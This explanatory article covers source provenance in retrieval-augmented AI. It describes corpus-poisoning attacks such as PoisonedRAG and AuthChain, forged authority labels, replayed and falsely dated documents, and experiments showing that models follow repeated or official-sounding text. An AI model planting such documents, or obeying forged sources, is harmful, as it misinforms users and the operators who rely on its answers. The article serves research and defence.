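# Source provenance and trust in retrieval-augmented AI: fake authority, replayed documents and false dates

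## How retrieval-augmented systems choose their sources, and how they can be deceived

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model before it answers. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and leaves out private records. With RAG, a company can connect the model to its contracts, handbooks or price lists, and change the answers by changing the documents. Many customer-service chatbots and legal research tools use RAG, as do the AI answers at the top of web search results. A search agent is a language model that runs its own web searches, reads the results and writes an answer.

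The answers are then only as reliable as the documents. Standard deployments assume that retrieved documents are trustworthy (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, *DenialRAG*, 2026), even though much of the material comes from people the operator does not control, such as website owners, wiki editors and users who upload files. Some of it may come from an impostor, and some may be genuine but out of date. A system's chance of detecting either problem depends on provenance, the record of where a document came from, who issued it, when, and what anyone has done to it since.

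For example, a customer might ask an online shop's chatbot how many days she has to return a purchase for a refund. The shop's corpus, the collection of documents the system retrieves from, contains three documents with an answer. The correct answer is 30 days, which is in the current policy, issued by the shop 90 days ago. An older policy, issued 720 days ago and since withdrawn, allowed 60 days. An outsider has also added a forged notice that gives the limit as 90 days.

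### Before the question arrives

The first judgement about trust is made when a document enters the corpus, though usually nobody thinks of it as one. In a private corpus, a document counts as a source because somebody with write access added it. On the open web, inclusion depends on the search engine. According to Google's guide for website owners, AI Overviews and AI Mode, its generated search answers, fetch pages through its core ranking systems, and a page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet. Search engines have long ranked pages partly by the links from other sites, so a good rank is some evidence of reputation. Ranking is the nearest thing to a trust judgement in most web-based systems, and it happens outside the language model, but nobody has to prove their identity to get a rank. Google also uses what it calls query fan-out, in which the model writes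 several related queries and runs them at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn also triggers a search for the best herbicides, so a page can enter an answer by ranking well for a question the user never asked.

Operators can restrict a system's searches to a list of approved domains. OpenAI's web search tool accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry also covers its subdomains. The company's example for a medical question allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Such a list treats everything on a site alike. For the shop, it would keep out a notice on a stranger's website, but it would let in a forgery planted on the shop's own help pages, as well as the withdrawn policy, which really did come from the shop. The software may also not always apply the list.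 One developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, about 6%. The count is unverified, but it is a reason to check which sources a system used.

Few of the defences that researchers have studied protect the corpus itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135 studies by the point in the pipeline where each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 attack studies, 42 involve tampering with the corpus before retrieval begins, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies work at that stage, through provenance, integrity checks or repair of the corpus. These figures count papers, not incidents, and a defence later in the pipeline may still catch a planted document.

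Once a document is added, software splits it into passages called chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the source information is lost at this step. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a chunk from a company filing which states that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter, but doesn't identify the company or the quarter. The shop has the same problem. If the word "withdrawn" is on the first page of the old policy and the 60-day rule is on the second, the chunk containing the rule looks valid.

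Retrieval systems are more likely to take a passage from the wrong document when the documents are similar. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often retrieved passages came from a document other than the one containing the answer. The share was over 95% in a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, which differ in little except names and dates. For example, a question about one company's agreement retrieved the heading of another company's. The researchers then had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters and added the summary to the start of every chunk from that document. This roughly halved the mismatch across their four legal datasets. Summaries written to lawyers' specifications did no better than generic ones.

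Anthropic had tried adding generic document summaries to chunks of code, fiction and scientific papers and saw very limited gains. It got better results when a model wrote an explanatory note of 50 to 100 tokens for each chunk. The two findings probably do not conflict, because a summary that names the parties helps most when the documents differ in little besides the names. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) also found that supplying the surrounding context improved search across a corpus for most of the splitting methods it compared. All these repairs restore context from the document itself without checking whether it is true, so a summary of the forged notice will still describe it as a refund notice from the shop.

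### Why similarity measures relevance and not trust

An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the customer's question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software computes a score for each passage:

s(Q, T) = sim( f(Q), g(T) )

Here Q is the question, T is a passage, f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (often the same model), and sim measures how close the two resulting vectors are, typically by cosine similarity or dot product. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where the developer chooses k, often between 5 and 20. Many systems also run BM25, an older ranking formula that rewards exact word matches, and merge the two rankings. BM25 helps with text such as error codes, which embeddings tend not to distinguish well.

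The formula has two inputs, both text, and whoever writes a passage controls one of them. It has no term for the passage's issuer, date or truth. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the two systems that established the approach, RAG by Lewis and colleagues and REALM by Guu and colleagues, retrieve purely by embedding similarity and have no mechanism for judging credibility.

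For the refund question, suppose the scores come out like this:

| Document | Refund period | Issued | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 30 days | 90 days ago | 0.82 |
| Withdrawn policy | 60 days | 720 days ago | 0.84 |
| Forged notice | 90 days | whatever date the forger wrote | 0.88 |

A system that passes on only the best match will answer 90 days. If it passes on the best two, the model gets the forgery and the withdrawn policy. In either case the correct document is missing from the prompt, so the model can't use it, however carefully it reads. Without the forgery, the withdrawn policy would still score 0.02 higher than the current one, perhaps only because its wording is closer to the customer's. The scoring has not malfunctioned, because all three documents are about refund periods and deserve a high score for relevance.

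Developers now build many embedding models from large language models that hold a lot of facts, but little of the ability to tell true statements from false ones seems to carry over. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested twelve published retrievers and rerankers, along with the language models they were built from. Each question offered four nearly identical sentences, one true and three with a small error, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". The language models typically picked the true sentence 60–70% of the time. The retrievers built from them mostly scored 25–35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

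When the researchers enlarged the best retriever's pool from four candidates to a thousand by adding sentences from other questions, its score fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. They interpreted this as a weakness in handling large pools. But a random guess among a thousand would be right only 0.1% of the time, so it seems to me that the retriever was very good at finding the right topic but little better than chance at picking the true sentence within it.

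Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 reword the true sentences to resemble the question as little as possible while keeping their meaning. On questions that the models had earlier got right, accuracy dropped to around 30%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, since a retriever that scores 33% has got some of its answers right by accident, and any change would undo those. Even so, wording clearly affects the ranking when the facts stay the same. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) argues more generally that most RAG systems have no setting that separates good evidence from text on the same subject.

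### Filters, rerankers and the finished prompt

Many databases store metadata with each passage, such as its web address, author, date and version number, which developers can use alongside similarity to choose sources. A filter that admits only documents from the past 365 days would drop the withdrawn policy and keep the current one, but it would also keep the forged notice if the forger gave it a recent date. Some systems instead add points for recency to the similarity score, which has the same weakness. Metadata is only as reliable as its source, and software often copies it from the document itself.

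Some systems then use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages before the answering model reads them. In tests, Anthropic retrieved the top 150 chunks and had a reranker choose 20. Combined with its explanatory notes and keyword search, this cut the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 from 5.7% to 1.9%. This improves relevance but not trustworthiness, since the rerankers that Wu and colleagues tested were also much worse than the language models they were built from at telling true sentences from false ones.

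Developers can build a source's reputation into the ranking by hand. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation in retrieved text, weights each claim by the web domain it comes from: 0.90 for encyclopedias, 0.80 for .gov and .edu addresses, 0.70 for major news outlets, 0.65 for .org, 0.50 for .com, 0.40 for unknown domains and 0.20 for forums. The rules match fragments of the address. If they are applied literally, a site with "wiki" in its name would get 0.90 whoever owned it, and almost anyone can register a .org. The shop and a forger with a lookalike .com address would both get 0.50. Such a table may well help against random rubbish from forums, but it is little help in judging a particular document from one shop.

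The software now assembles the prompt from the operator's instructions, the surviving passages and the question. The developer decides whether each passage carries a title, an address or a date. Without such labels, the answering model can judge a passage only by its wording. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe how models often follow a retrieved passage that contradicts what they learned in training, so long as it is coherent and sounds authoritative. Stronger models may resist more, because they check claims against their own knowledge. But RAG is meant to make models follow the retrieved passage. The shop wants its 30 days to override whatever the model has learned about refunds elsewhere, and the model has no independent knowledge of that shop's refund period to check the passage against.

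The system produces the answer and its citations last. In OpenAI's tool, a citation contains a web address, a title and the place in the answer where the model used the source, but not the issuer or the date. A separate field lists every address the model consulted. That list is often longer than the list of citations, so a document can shape an answer that does not cite it. Developers can also restrict the tool to cached or indexed pages, so the copy it reads may be older than the page a user sees after clicking the link. A correct citation also does not make a document valid. If the chatbot answers "60 days" and links to the withdrawn policy, it cites its source correctly but misinforms the customer.

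### Four questions and three deceptions

To know whether the refund answer deserves belief, someone or something has to settle four matters:

1. Who issued the document?
2. Is it unaltered?
3. When did the issuer publish it?
4. Does it still apply?

People often confuse these four questions. The shop did issue the withdrawn policy, nobody has altered it, and its date is true, but it is no longer in force. A digital signature can help show who issued a document and whether it has been altered, and it can help confirm the date if the issuer signs that as well. Whether the document is still in force is harder to check, because that usually depends on a later event outside the document, such as the shop's decision to withdraw the policy.

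A document's age is a poor guide to whether it applies to a question. A 720-day-old policy may still be in force after one written last week has lapsed. The relevant test is temporal applicability, which means whether what a document says is in force at the time the question is about. If a shop honours the terms in force on the day of sale, a customer disputing a purchase from two years ago may need an old policy that would be wrong for other customers.

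Security surveys tend to group these problems together. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list poisoned corpora and stale documents in one row of their table of weaknesses, with source allowlists, provenance labels and freshness checks as defences. These defences are not interchangeable, because an allowlist concerns who issued a document and a freshness check concerns when it was issued. A freshness check can provide only a guess about whether the document still applies.

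Each of the three deceptions supplies a false answer to a different question.

**Fake authority** is content falsely presented as coming from, or endorsed by, a trusted person or institution. The forged notice with the shop's name at the top is a clear example. Another is a genuine policy in which an intruder has changed 30 days to 90, because the new number appears to come from the shop. That policy also fails the test of being unaltered.

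**Replay** means presenting a genuine but old or withdrawn document or record as if it were current. The answer to "does it still apply?" is false, but the other three answers can all be true, so a check for tampering finds nothing. *TRAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that act on results from software tools, includes the same pattern among its failure types. In this failure, the agent reuses a result that was valid when the tool produced it, although the permissions, the policy or other conditions have since changed.

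**Temporal spoofing** means falsifying a document's date or falsely labelling it as the latest version. Putting the withdrawn policy back on the help page unchanged is replay, but adding last week's date to it first makes it temporal spoofing.

An attacker can combine these methods. The forged notice would be more convincing with yesterday's date and a statement that it replaces all earlier policies. The same wrong answer can also arise without an attacker, if the shop forgot to take the old policy down. The old policy is then a superseded document, meaning a genuine document whose content was once correct but has since been replaced. The retriever cannot distinguish this oversight from a replay.

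### PoisonedRAG and the attack success rate

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) made corpus poisoning a research subject of its own. Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in a corpus so that the system gives a false answer. In the paper, the attacker picks a question and a false answer to it. They can only add a few texts to the corpus, and cannot read it or query the language model. Each text must score high enough for the retriever to fetch it and, once in the prompt, must lead the model to the chosen answer.

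The researchers also tested texts built to meet only one of the two conditions. On a corpus of 2,681,468 texts, mostly harmless, those that met only the retrieval condition filled all five places in the prompt but produced the attacker's answer for just 3% of questions. Texts written only to mislead the model produced it for 69%, because the retriever fetched about half of them anyway. On another corpus, the retriever fetched nearly all of them, and they produced the attacker's answer every time. Texts built to meet both conditions, five per question, produced the attacker's answer for 97% of questions on the first corpus. The answering model was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

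That 97% is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose a tester plants one forged refund notice for each of 50 shops and asks one question per shop. The notice reaches the prompt in 40 cases, and in 30 of those the model repeats the false refund period. The ASR is 30/50, or 60%. A tester who counted only the cases where the notice reached the prompt would report 30/40, or 75%, for the same system. Other wrong answers, such as an invented period of 14 days, do not count towards either figure.

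The measured success rate also depends on how testers decide whether an attack worked. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. For GPT-4 this gave a success rate of 97%, compared with 92% when they read the responses themselves. For PaLM 2 the two rates were 97% and 98%. Zhurekbay and colleagues use the same rule for an attack whose planted passage names both the right answer and the wrong one. The rule seems riskier to me there, because a response that mentions the wrong answer to reject it would count as a success.

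The original result depended on the number of planted texts. With five planted texts per question and five places in the prompt, the attacker's texts filled about 96% of the places, so the prompt rarely contained a correct passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved, which is hard to achieve in a corpus with many correct texts on the subject. In the refund example, two genuine documents outnumber the one forgery.

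Later attacks therefore use a single document and try to make it more convincing. One adds invented citations to experts or institutions, and another presents the false answer as a recent correction. In 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five single-document attacks on eight language models and found that none was the most effective in every case. Success depended strongly on which model read the document, so an attack success rate measured on one model cannot be assumed to hold for another.

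## Named sources in conflict: the Heidelberg experiment

Retrieval often puts contradictory passages into the same prompt. If the chatbot receives both the shop's current policy and the forged notice, it has 30 days from one document and 90 from the other, and usually has to choose one. Researchers first studied which kinds of text models follow in such conflicts, and only later whether the named source affects the choice.

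Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested the effect of the text alone. They wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and used Google to find real web paragraphs on each side. A model read a "yes" paragraph and a "no" paragraph, in both orders, and had to choose an answer each time. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. When the researchers edited the paragraphs to add scientific references or make the tone more neutral, the win rate stayed about the same or fell. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude Instant. In all except GPT-4, the win rate also rose strongly with the embedding similarity between paragraph and question,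 so most of these models weighed evidence somewhat as a retriever does.

Wan and colleagues gave the models no web addresses, dates or page headings, so their experiment could not show how a publisher's name would affect the models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), from Heidelberg University and the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies, kept the text constant and changed the name above it.

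### Invented facts from invented sources

Real facts would have distorted the measurement, because a model may ignore both documents and give a famous politician's birth date from its training data. Real newspapers cause a similar problem, because a model's response to the New York Times combines its response to newspapers in general with whatever it has learned about that paper's politics and readers.

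Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, organizations and other entities from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and made altered copies that each differed in one attribute. In one pair, two tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner. One gives her birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, but the tables are otherwise identical. The full set contains 7,440 pairs.

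The sources were fictional too. Newspaper names followed the patterns of real American titles, with an invented town. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". The researchers named individuals by combining common first names and surnames, and generated social media handles from two random words and four digits.

They tested 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. In preliminary checks, each model correctly identified the type of source from its name at least 98% of the time. With no sources shown, the models chose the altered fact in 49–54% of cases, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

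### The source preference metric

Each prompt contained the two tables, a question and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers did not let the model write a reply. They read off the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B and scaled them to add up to 1. They did this once with unlabelled tables and once with a source named above each table. The source preference is the difference:

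SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Here C is the prompt without source labels, C′ is the same prompt with them, and P(A | …) is the probability of the answer in table A. Suppose a model gives Sarah Kim's 1986 birth date a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a label, and that putting the civil registry's name above the table with that date and a social media handle above the other raises the probability to 0.71. The preference is 0.71 − 0.52 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points in favour of the registry. The paper reports the average over all the pairs.

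"Preference" here means a measured shift in probability, so a source can have a positive score even when the model favors the other source's answer. A rise from 0.20 to 0.39 would also score 0.19, but the registry's date would still be the less likely answer.

The main complication was that many of the models favoured the first table, or the second, whatever it contained. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders so that neither source benefited from its position, but a strong position bias still hides part of the labels' effect. If a model gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever answer comes first, the label effect that raised 0.52 to 0.71 would raise 0.95 only to about 0.98, assuming the label adds the same amount to the log-odds. Models with more position bias showed weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), and the researchers think they have, if anything, underestimated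 the effect of the labels.

### Government, then newspapers, then individuals

When one table had a named source and the other was labelled "No source available", all 13 models shifted towards the named source, even if it was only a social media handle. The label may have caused part of this shift, since it reads rather like a warning. When the researchers left it out in a follow-up test, almost all the models still favoured agencies and newspapers, though less strongly. The effect of naming an individual varied from model to model. The advantage of naming a source is therefore well supported for institutions but doubtful for individuals.

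When both sides had a named source, 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The researchers combined the models' rankings by treating each as a ballot in a single transferable vote, an election method. Government came first, then newspapers, then people and social media users. Three changes to the prompt, including a reworded instruction and different answer symbols, produced the same overall order.

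Part of the government's lead may come from the choice of agencies. The researchers matched the type of agency to the type of entity, and a civil registry is the right place to check a birth date, whereas the newspapers had general titles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested real publishers, journals and shops and found that this kind of fit matters a great deal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when its name was on health papers and 19% when it was on computer vision papers.

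Within each source type, every model also leaned towards the more popular source. Schuster and colleagues gave each newspaper a circulation figure, either 100–5,000 or 25,000–600,000, and each social media user a follower count, either below 100 or at least 1,000. To rule out a simple preference for larger numbers, they presented the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared. However, when Khan and colleagues tested real outlets, some models favoured accounts with fewer followers. Personal details such as age, gender and academic title had only weak effects in the Heidelberg test.

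### Stated preferences and refusals to answer

The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing any documents. They compared the replies with the models' behaviour in 195 cases (15 contrasts between sources, each on 13 models). In 139 cases the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was stronger. In 38 it was significant in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, leaned towards younger people when resolving a conflict but rated older people as more credible when asked. Wan and colleagues similarly found that the ratings models gave to single paragraphs had little to do with which paragraphs won. An operator who wants to know which sources a chatbot will follow has to test it on conflicting documents, because its stated preferences are unreliable.

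A forced choice between A and B could create preferences that a model would not show if it could decline. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the correct reply for the unlabelled tables, because nothing favours either date. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without source labels. Only Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average above 50% in either condition. Eleven models ranked the sources in the same order as before.

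### Repetition outweighs the source

The next experiments set the strongest type of source, a government agency, against the weakest, social media users. The agency gave one fact, and the users gave the other in three different arrangements. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the source preference from its value with one table from each source, averaged over the 13 models.

| Social media side | Average change, in percentage points |
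|---|---|
| Same table twice, under two different usernames | 33.9 |
| Same table twice, under one username | 30.0 |
| One table, with two usernames above it | 6.2 |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models kept favoring the government's claim. Repeating the text changed the models' answers, while the number of users behind it made little difference. A reader counting witnesses would treat the two arrangements with two users alike and give no extra weight to one user repeating the table. Two random usernames are only a weak majority, though, and separate websites that agree could count for more.

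Even when a table had no source, repeating it was mostly enough to overturn the earlier preference for one with a named source. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after encountering it a second time.

Other studies support the finding for conflicts between documents, but less so for belief in general. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used paraphrases instead of exact copies and gave models up to ten documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. With one or two documents, Llama-3.1-70B needed distinct evidence before it changed its answer, but as the number grew, paraphrases of the same evidence gained influence faster than new evidence did. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had models rate statements in a simulated social media feed, and only Gemma-3-4B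 showed a genuine illusory truth effect. Those models rated single statements, whereas a model choosing between two conflicting answers sees another mention of one answer with every copy.

The corpus-poisoning attack by Zou and colleagues worked mostly by crowding the correct passage out of the prompt. The Heidelberg results suggest that copies could help an attacker even when the correct passage is in the prompt and attributed to a more respected source.

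### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues first tried instructing the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to be swayed by simple repetition. This generally weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model went back to ranking the sources as it had without repetition.

They then retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the set. They kept one copy of it unchanged as a "teacher" and adjusted a second copy, the "student". For each conflict, the student saw a prompt in which one table appeared twice, and the training moved its answer probabilities towards those that the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A second term held the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. Together, the quantity to minimize was:

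L = 0.2 · D( teacher(U) ‖ student(U) ) + 0.8 · D( teacher(U) ‖ student(R) )

U is the prompt without repetition, and R is the prompt with it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The researchers trained the student using only newspapers and private individuals as sources and tested it using only government agencies and social media users, so it could not pass by memorizing particular types of source. They tested the student together with an instruction to consider credibility, so the results reflect the combined effect of the training and the instruction.

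| Contest | Repetition effect before | After | Preference for government before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. The first row contains the paper's two main results: repetition bias fell by 79.2%, and 72.5% of the original preference remained. In the second row, repetition bias fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government sources nearly tripled. The paper describes this as a slight increase, and it is small in absolute terms, but the aim was to leave the preference unchanged.

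Deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem in this experiment, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that the training is still justified because duplicates are harder to remove from a real corpus, and a system should not remove them without considering who issued them. The method has been shown to work on only one small model. It also teaches consistency rather than accuracy, so a student that prefers the government's version despite repetition will also prefer a forged government notice.

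### Why a source label is worth forging

Every agency in the experiment was fictitious. The models shifted towards the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights because of one line of text, and they could not check that the registry existed or had issued the table. A forger who can write that line may not need to impersonate a real body, because an official-sounding name was enough here. Invented expert endorsements and citations gain authority in a similar way.

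The forged refund notice could gain even more if chunking has separated the genuine policy's 30-day rule from the shop's name. If the forger repeats the shop's name next to the 90-day rule, the model receives the false rule with a named source and the true rule without one. In that kind of comparison, the government label added 29.6 points for Gemma-3-4B.

This finding may not fully carry over to current systems. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they answered by picking a letter without reasoning first. They were given English tables that were identical except for one value. Ordinary passages also differ in tone, detail and plausibility, any of which could outweigh a source's name.

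Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, avoided several of these limits. They tested 12 agent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which searched the live web for products, hotels and research papers. In one experiment, they paired two items that met the same requirements, one from a site the model tended to favour and one from a site it tended to avoid, and swapped their displayed sources. The same item did better under the favoured site's name for every model in all three domains. For products, the gain ranged from 19.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.7 for Llama-4-Maverick. For hotels, it ranged from 2.5 to 24.1 points, and the smallest of those gains could be due to chance.

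The preference could also outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs where the model chose only one item and one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the model chose the worse one in 68% of cases (the median across models and domains), compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. The result shows that source labels still influence newer models that run their own searches, although choosing a hotel is different from deciding which of two facts is true.

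When the researchers hid all source information and then restored it in stages, the web address alone brought back most of the model's preference. That offers defenders some good news, because a forger can type any name at the top of a page but has to control a domain to publish under it. However, the researchers restored the names in the text after the address, when the names mostly repeated what the model could already see, so the experiment does not show how much effect a name would have alone.

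Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from made-up shops, always rewarding the choice of the better product. One shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good. A model may learn to trust a name because it has usually been a good sign, and an impostor can exploit that trust by using the name.

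The same weakness extends to reports about where an answer came from. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested this by keeping a false claim constant and varying its stated source. Models followed the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when it was just the user's belief. When a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned the answer, most models moved nearly as far toward it as they did when the tool itself returned it.

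A model can also undervalue a genuine source because of how it is named. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its genuine handle on X. The model apparently did not connect the handle with the organization. A model can therefore favour an impostor who uses the full name over the real account, which is why Khan and colleagues warn of brand impersonation.

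Even capable models can trust a respectable-looking source that makes a false claim they are able to detect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on sources whose statistics were impossible. In one case, an analyst in a workplace chat reported a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. At a rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when asked to review the claim on its own. When the same kind of claim appeared among four disagreeing sources, the model questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those it still endorsed the analyst. Instructions to check the statistics made some models more sceptical of valid figures as well as impossible ones. A forged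 shop name contains no numerical error for a model to find, so the software has to establish who issued a document before the model reads it.

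## False claims attributed to experts and institutions

A writer can falsely claim an institution's backing without impersonating it. In the refund example, a shopping blog could publish a post under its own name, falsely claiming that the national consumer agency had reviewed the shop's terms and confirmed a 90-day limit. Checking who published the post would not expose the lie, because the blog is correctly identified and only the claim about the agency is false.

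*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, a corpus-poisoning attack that plants one document per question. The document combines a chain of supporting evidence for a false answer with the supposed backing of an authority. The use of an authority draws on what social psychologists call the authority effect, people's tendency to follow whoever appears to be an expert.

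### How AuthChain builds its document

AuthChain plants one text per question, compared with five in the attack by Zou and colleagues, so that text has to override the other documents the retriever returns. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the correct answer is Kosovo and the attacker wants the model to answer "Nagorno-Karabakh". A plain false document fails here because the other retrieved documents mention Kosovo and the model learned the correct answer in training.

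AuthChain first uses a language model to identify the question's intent, the people, places and events it mentions, and how they are connected. The model then drafts a passage that gives the attacker's answer. In further calls, the model checks whether the passage covers all these elements and revises it if it doesn't, which took 1.3 rounds on average.

A planted passage that contains the whole chain of evidence has an advantage in both retrieval and answering. One question in HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one fact, is about the founding year of the college that the 1971 Oklahoma State Cowboys football team played for. A correct answer may need one article about the team and another about the university. A single planted passage can connect the team, the university and a wrong year. The passage then resembles the whole question, which raises its similarity score, and the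 answering model does not have to combine facts from separate articles.

The authority passage is mainly for the reading stage, where it is meant to override what the answering model learned in training. A language model writes the passage, choosing an institution suited to the subject and claiming, with recent dates, that the institution supports the false answer. The endorsement is invented even when the institution is real.

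### What each part contributes

Chang and colleagues tested 300 questions, 100 each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (questions with answers in web documents). The retriever fetched five documents per question. The six answering models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3. For comparison, they also ran a single-document version of PoisonedRAG and an attack called HijackRAG, whose document contains an instruction to give a particular answer. They counted successes by the same lenient rule as Zou and colleagues.

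The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the six models. The figure in brackets is the share of questions for which the retriever fetched the planted document.

| Planted document | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HijackRAG | 56.0 (100) | 36.0 (81) | 43.7 (87) |
| PoisonedRAG | 59.5 (100) | 44.8 (93) | 56.2 (97) |
| Evidence chain alone | 72.5 (99) | 56.7 (89) | 61.8 (93) |
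| Authority passage alone | 77.3 (99) | 58.0 (68) | 55.2 (65) |
| AuthChain (both) | 87.0 (98) | 81.5 (91) | 77.8 (94) |

The paper attributes an improvement of 10.0–18.6 percentage points to the authority content. Averaged over all models and datasets, the authority passage alone succeeded in 63.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% for PoisonedRAG and 45.2% for HijackRAG, although the gap with HijackRAG is 18.3 points on these published figures. These documents differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the authority wording. Adding the authority passage to the evidence chain measures that effect better. It raised the average success rate from 63.7% to 82.1%, or 18.4 points. The retriever fetched the two versions about equally often, so nearly all of that gain must have come at the reading stage.

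When the authority passage was used alone, the retriever fetched it for only about two-thirds of the questions in MS-MARCO and Natural Questions. But once in the prompt, it seems to have been more persuasive than the evidence chain. Dividing each success rate by its retrieval rate gives 78–85% for the authority passage and 64–73% for the evidence chain. This calculation is rough, since the retriever may have fetched the authority passage mostly for easier questions.

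Another experiment used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. The researchers replaced the right answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then made a second, "endorsed" version of each false document by adding text invoking an authority. When half the available documents were correct, the plain false version succeeded in 32% of cases and the endorsed version in 61%, averaged over three GPT models. When three-quarters were correct, the plain version succeeded in 9% and the endorsed version in 45%. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, at 2.5% against 46.1%.

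This is the paper's strongest evidence that authority wording can override both a model's knowledge and a majority of correct documents. However, unlike the plain version, the endorsed version also contained recent dates and probably stated the false answer an additional time. Repetition alone swayed the models in the Heidelberg experiment, so the institution's name may account for only part of the difference in results.

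The evidence chain can also make true documents more persuasive. When Chang and colleagues rewrote true documents this way and set them against an equal number of false ones, the models' accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. A shop might therefore protect its own policy a little by stating its name, the kind of purchase and the refund period in one paragraph.

### Defences and later measurements

Chang and colleagues also tested AuthChain against two systems designed to cope with unreliable documents. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG has it compare them with its own knowledge. Chang and colleagues emphasize that AuthChain beat the other attacks against both systems, but its average success rate fell from 82% to 42% under InstructRAG and 33% under AstuteRAG. PoisonedRAG's rate fell to 31% and 11%. Both systems therefore helped, but AstuteRAG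 was much less effective against AuthChain, whose false document includes an endorsement and a complete argument.

Rewording the user's question made little difference to AuthChain, but an earlier conversation on the same subject weakened it. After three rounds of conversation, the attack's average success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 79% to 57%. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have contained support for the right answer. The design of the whole system can matter even more. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested a different single-document attack on four systems built around the same model, and the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 81.9%.

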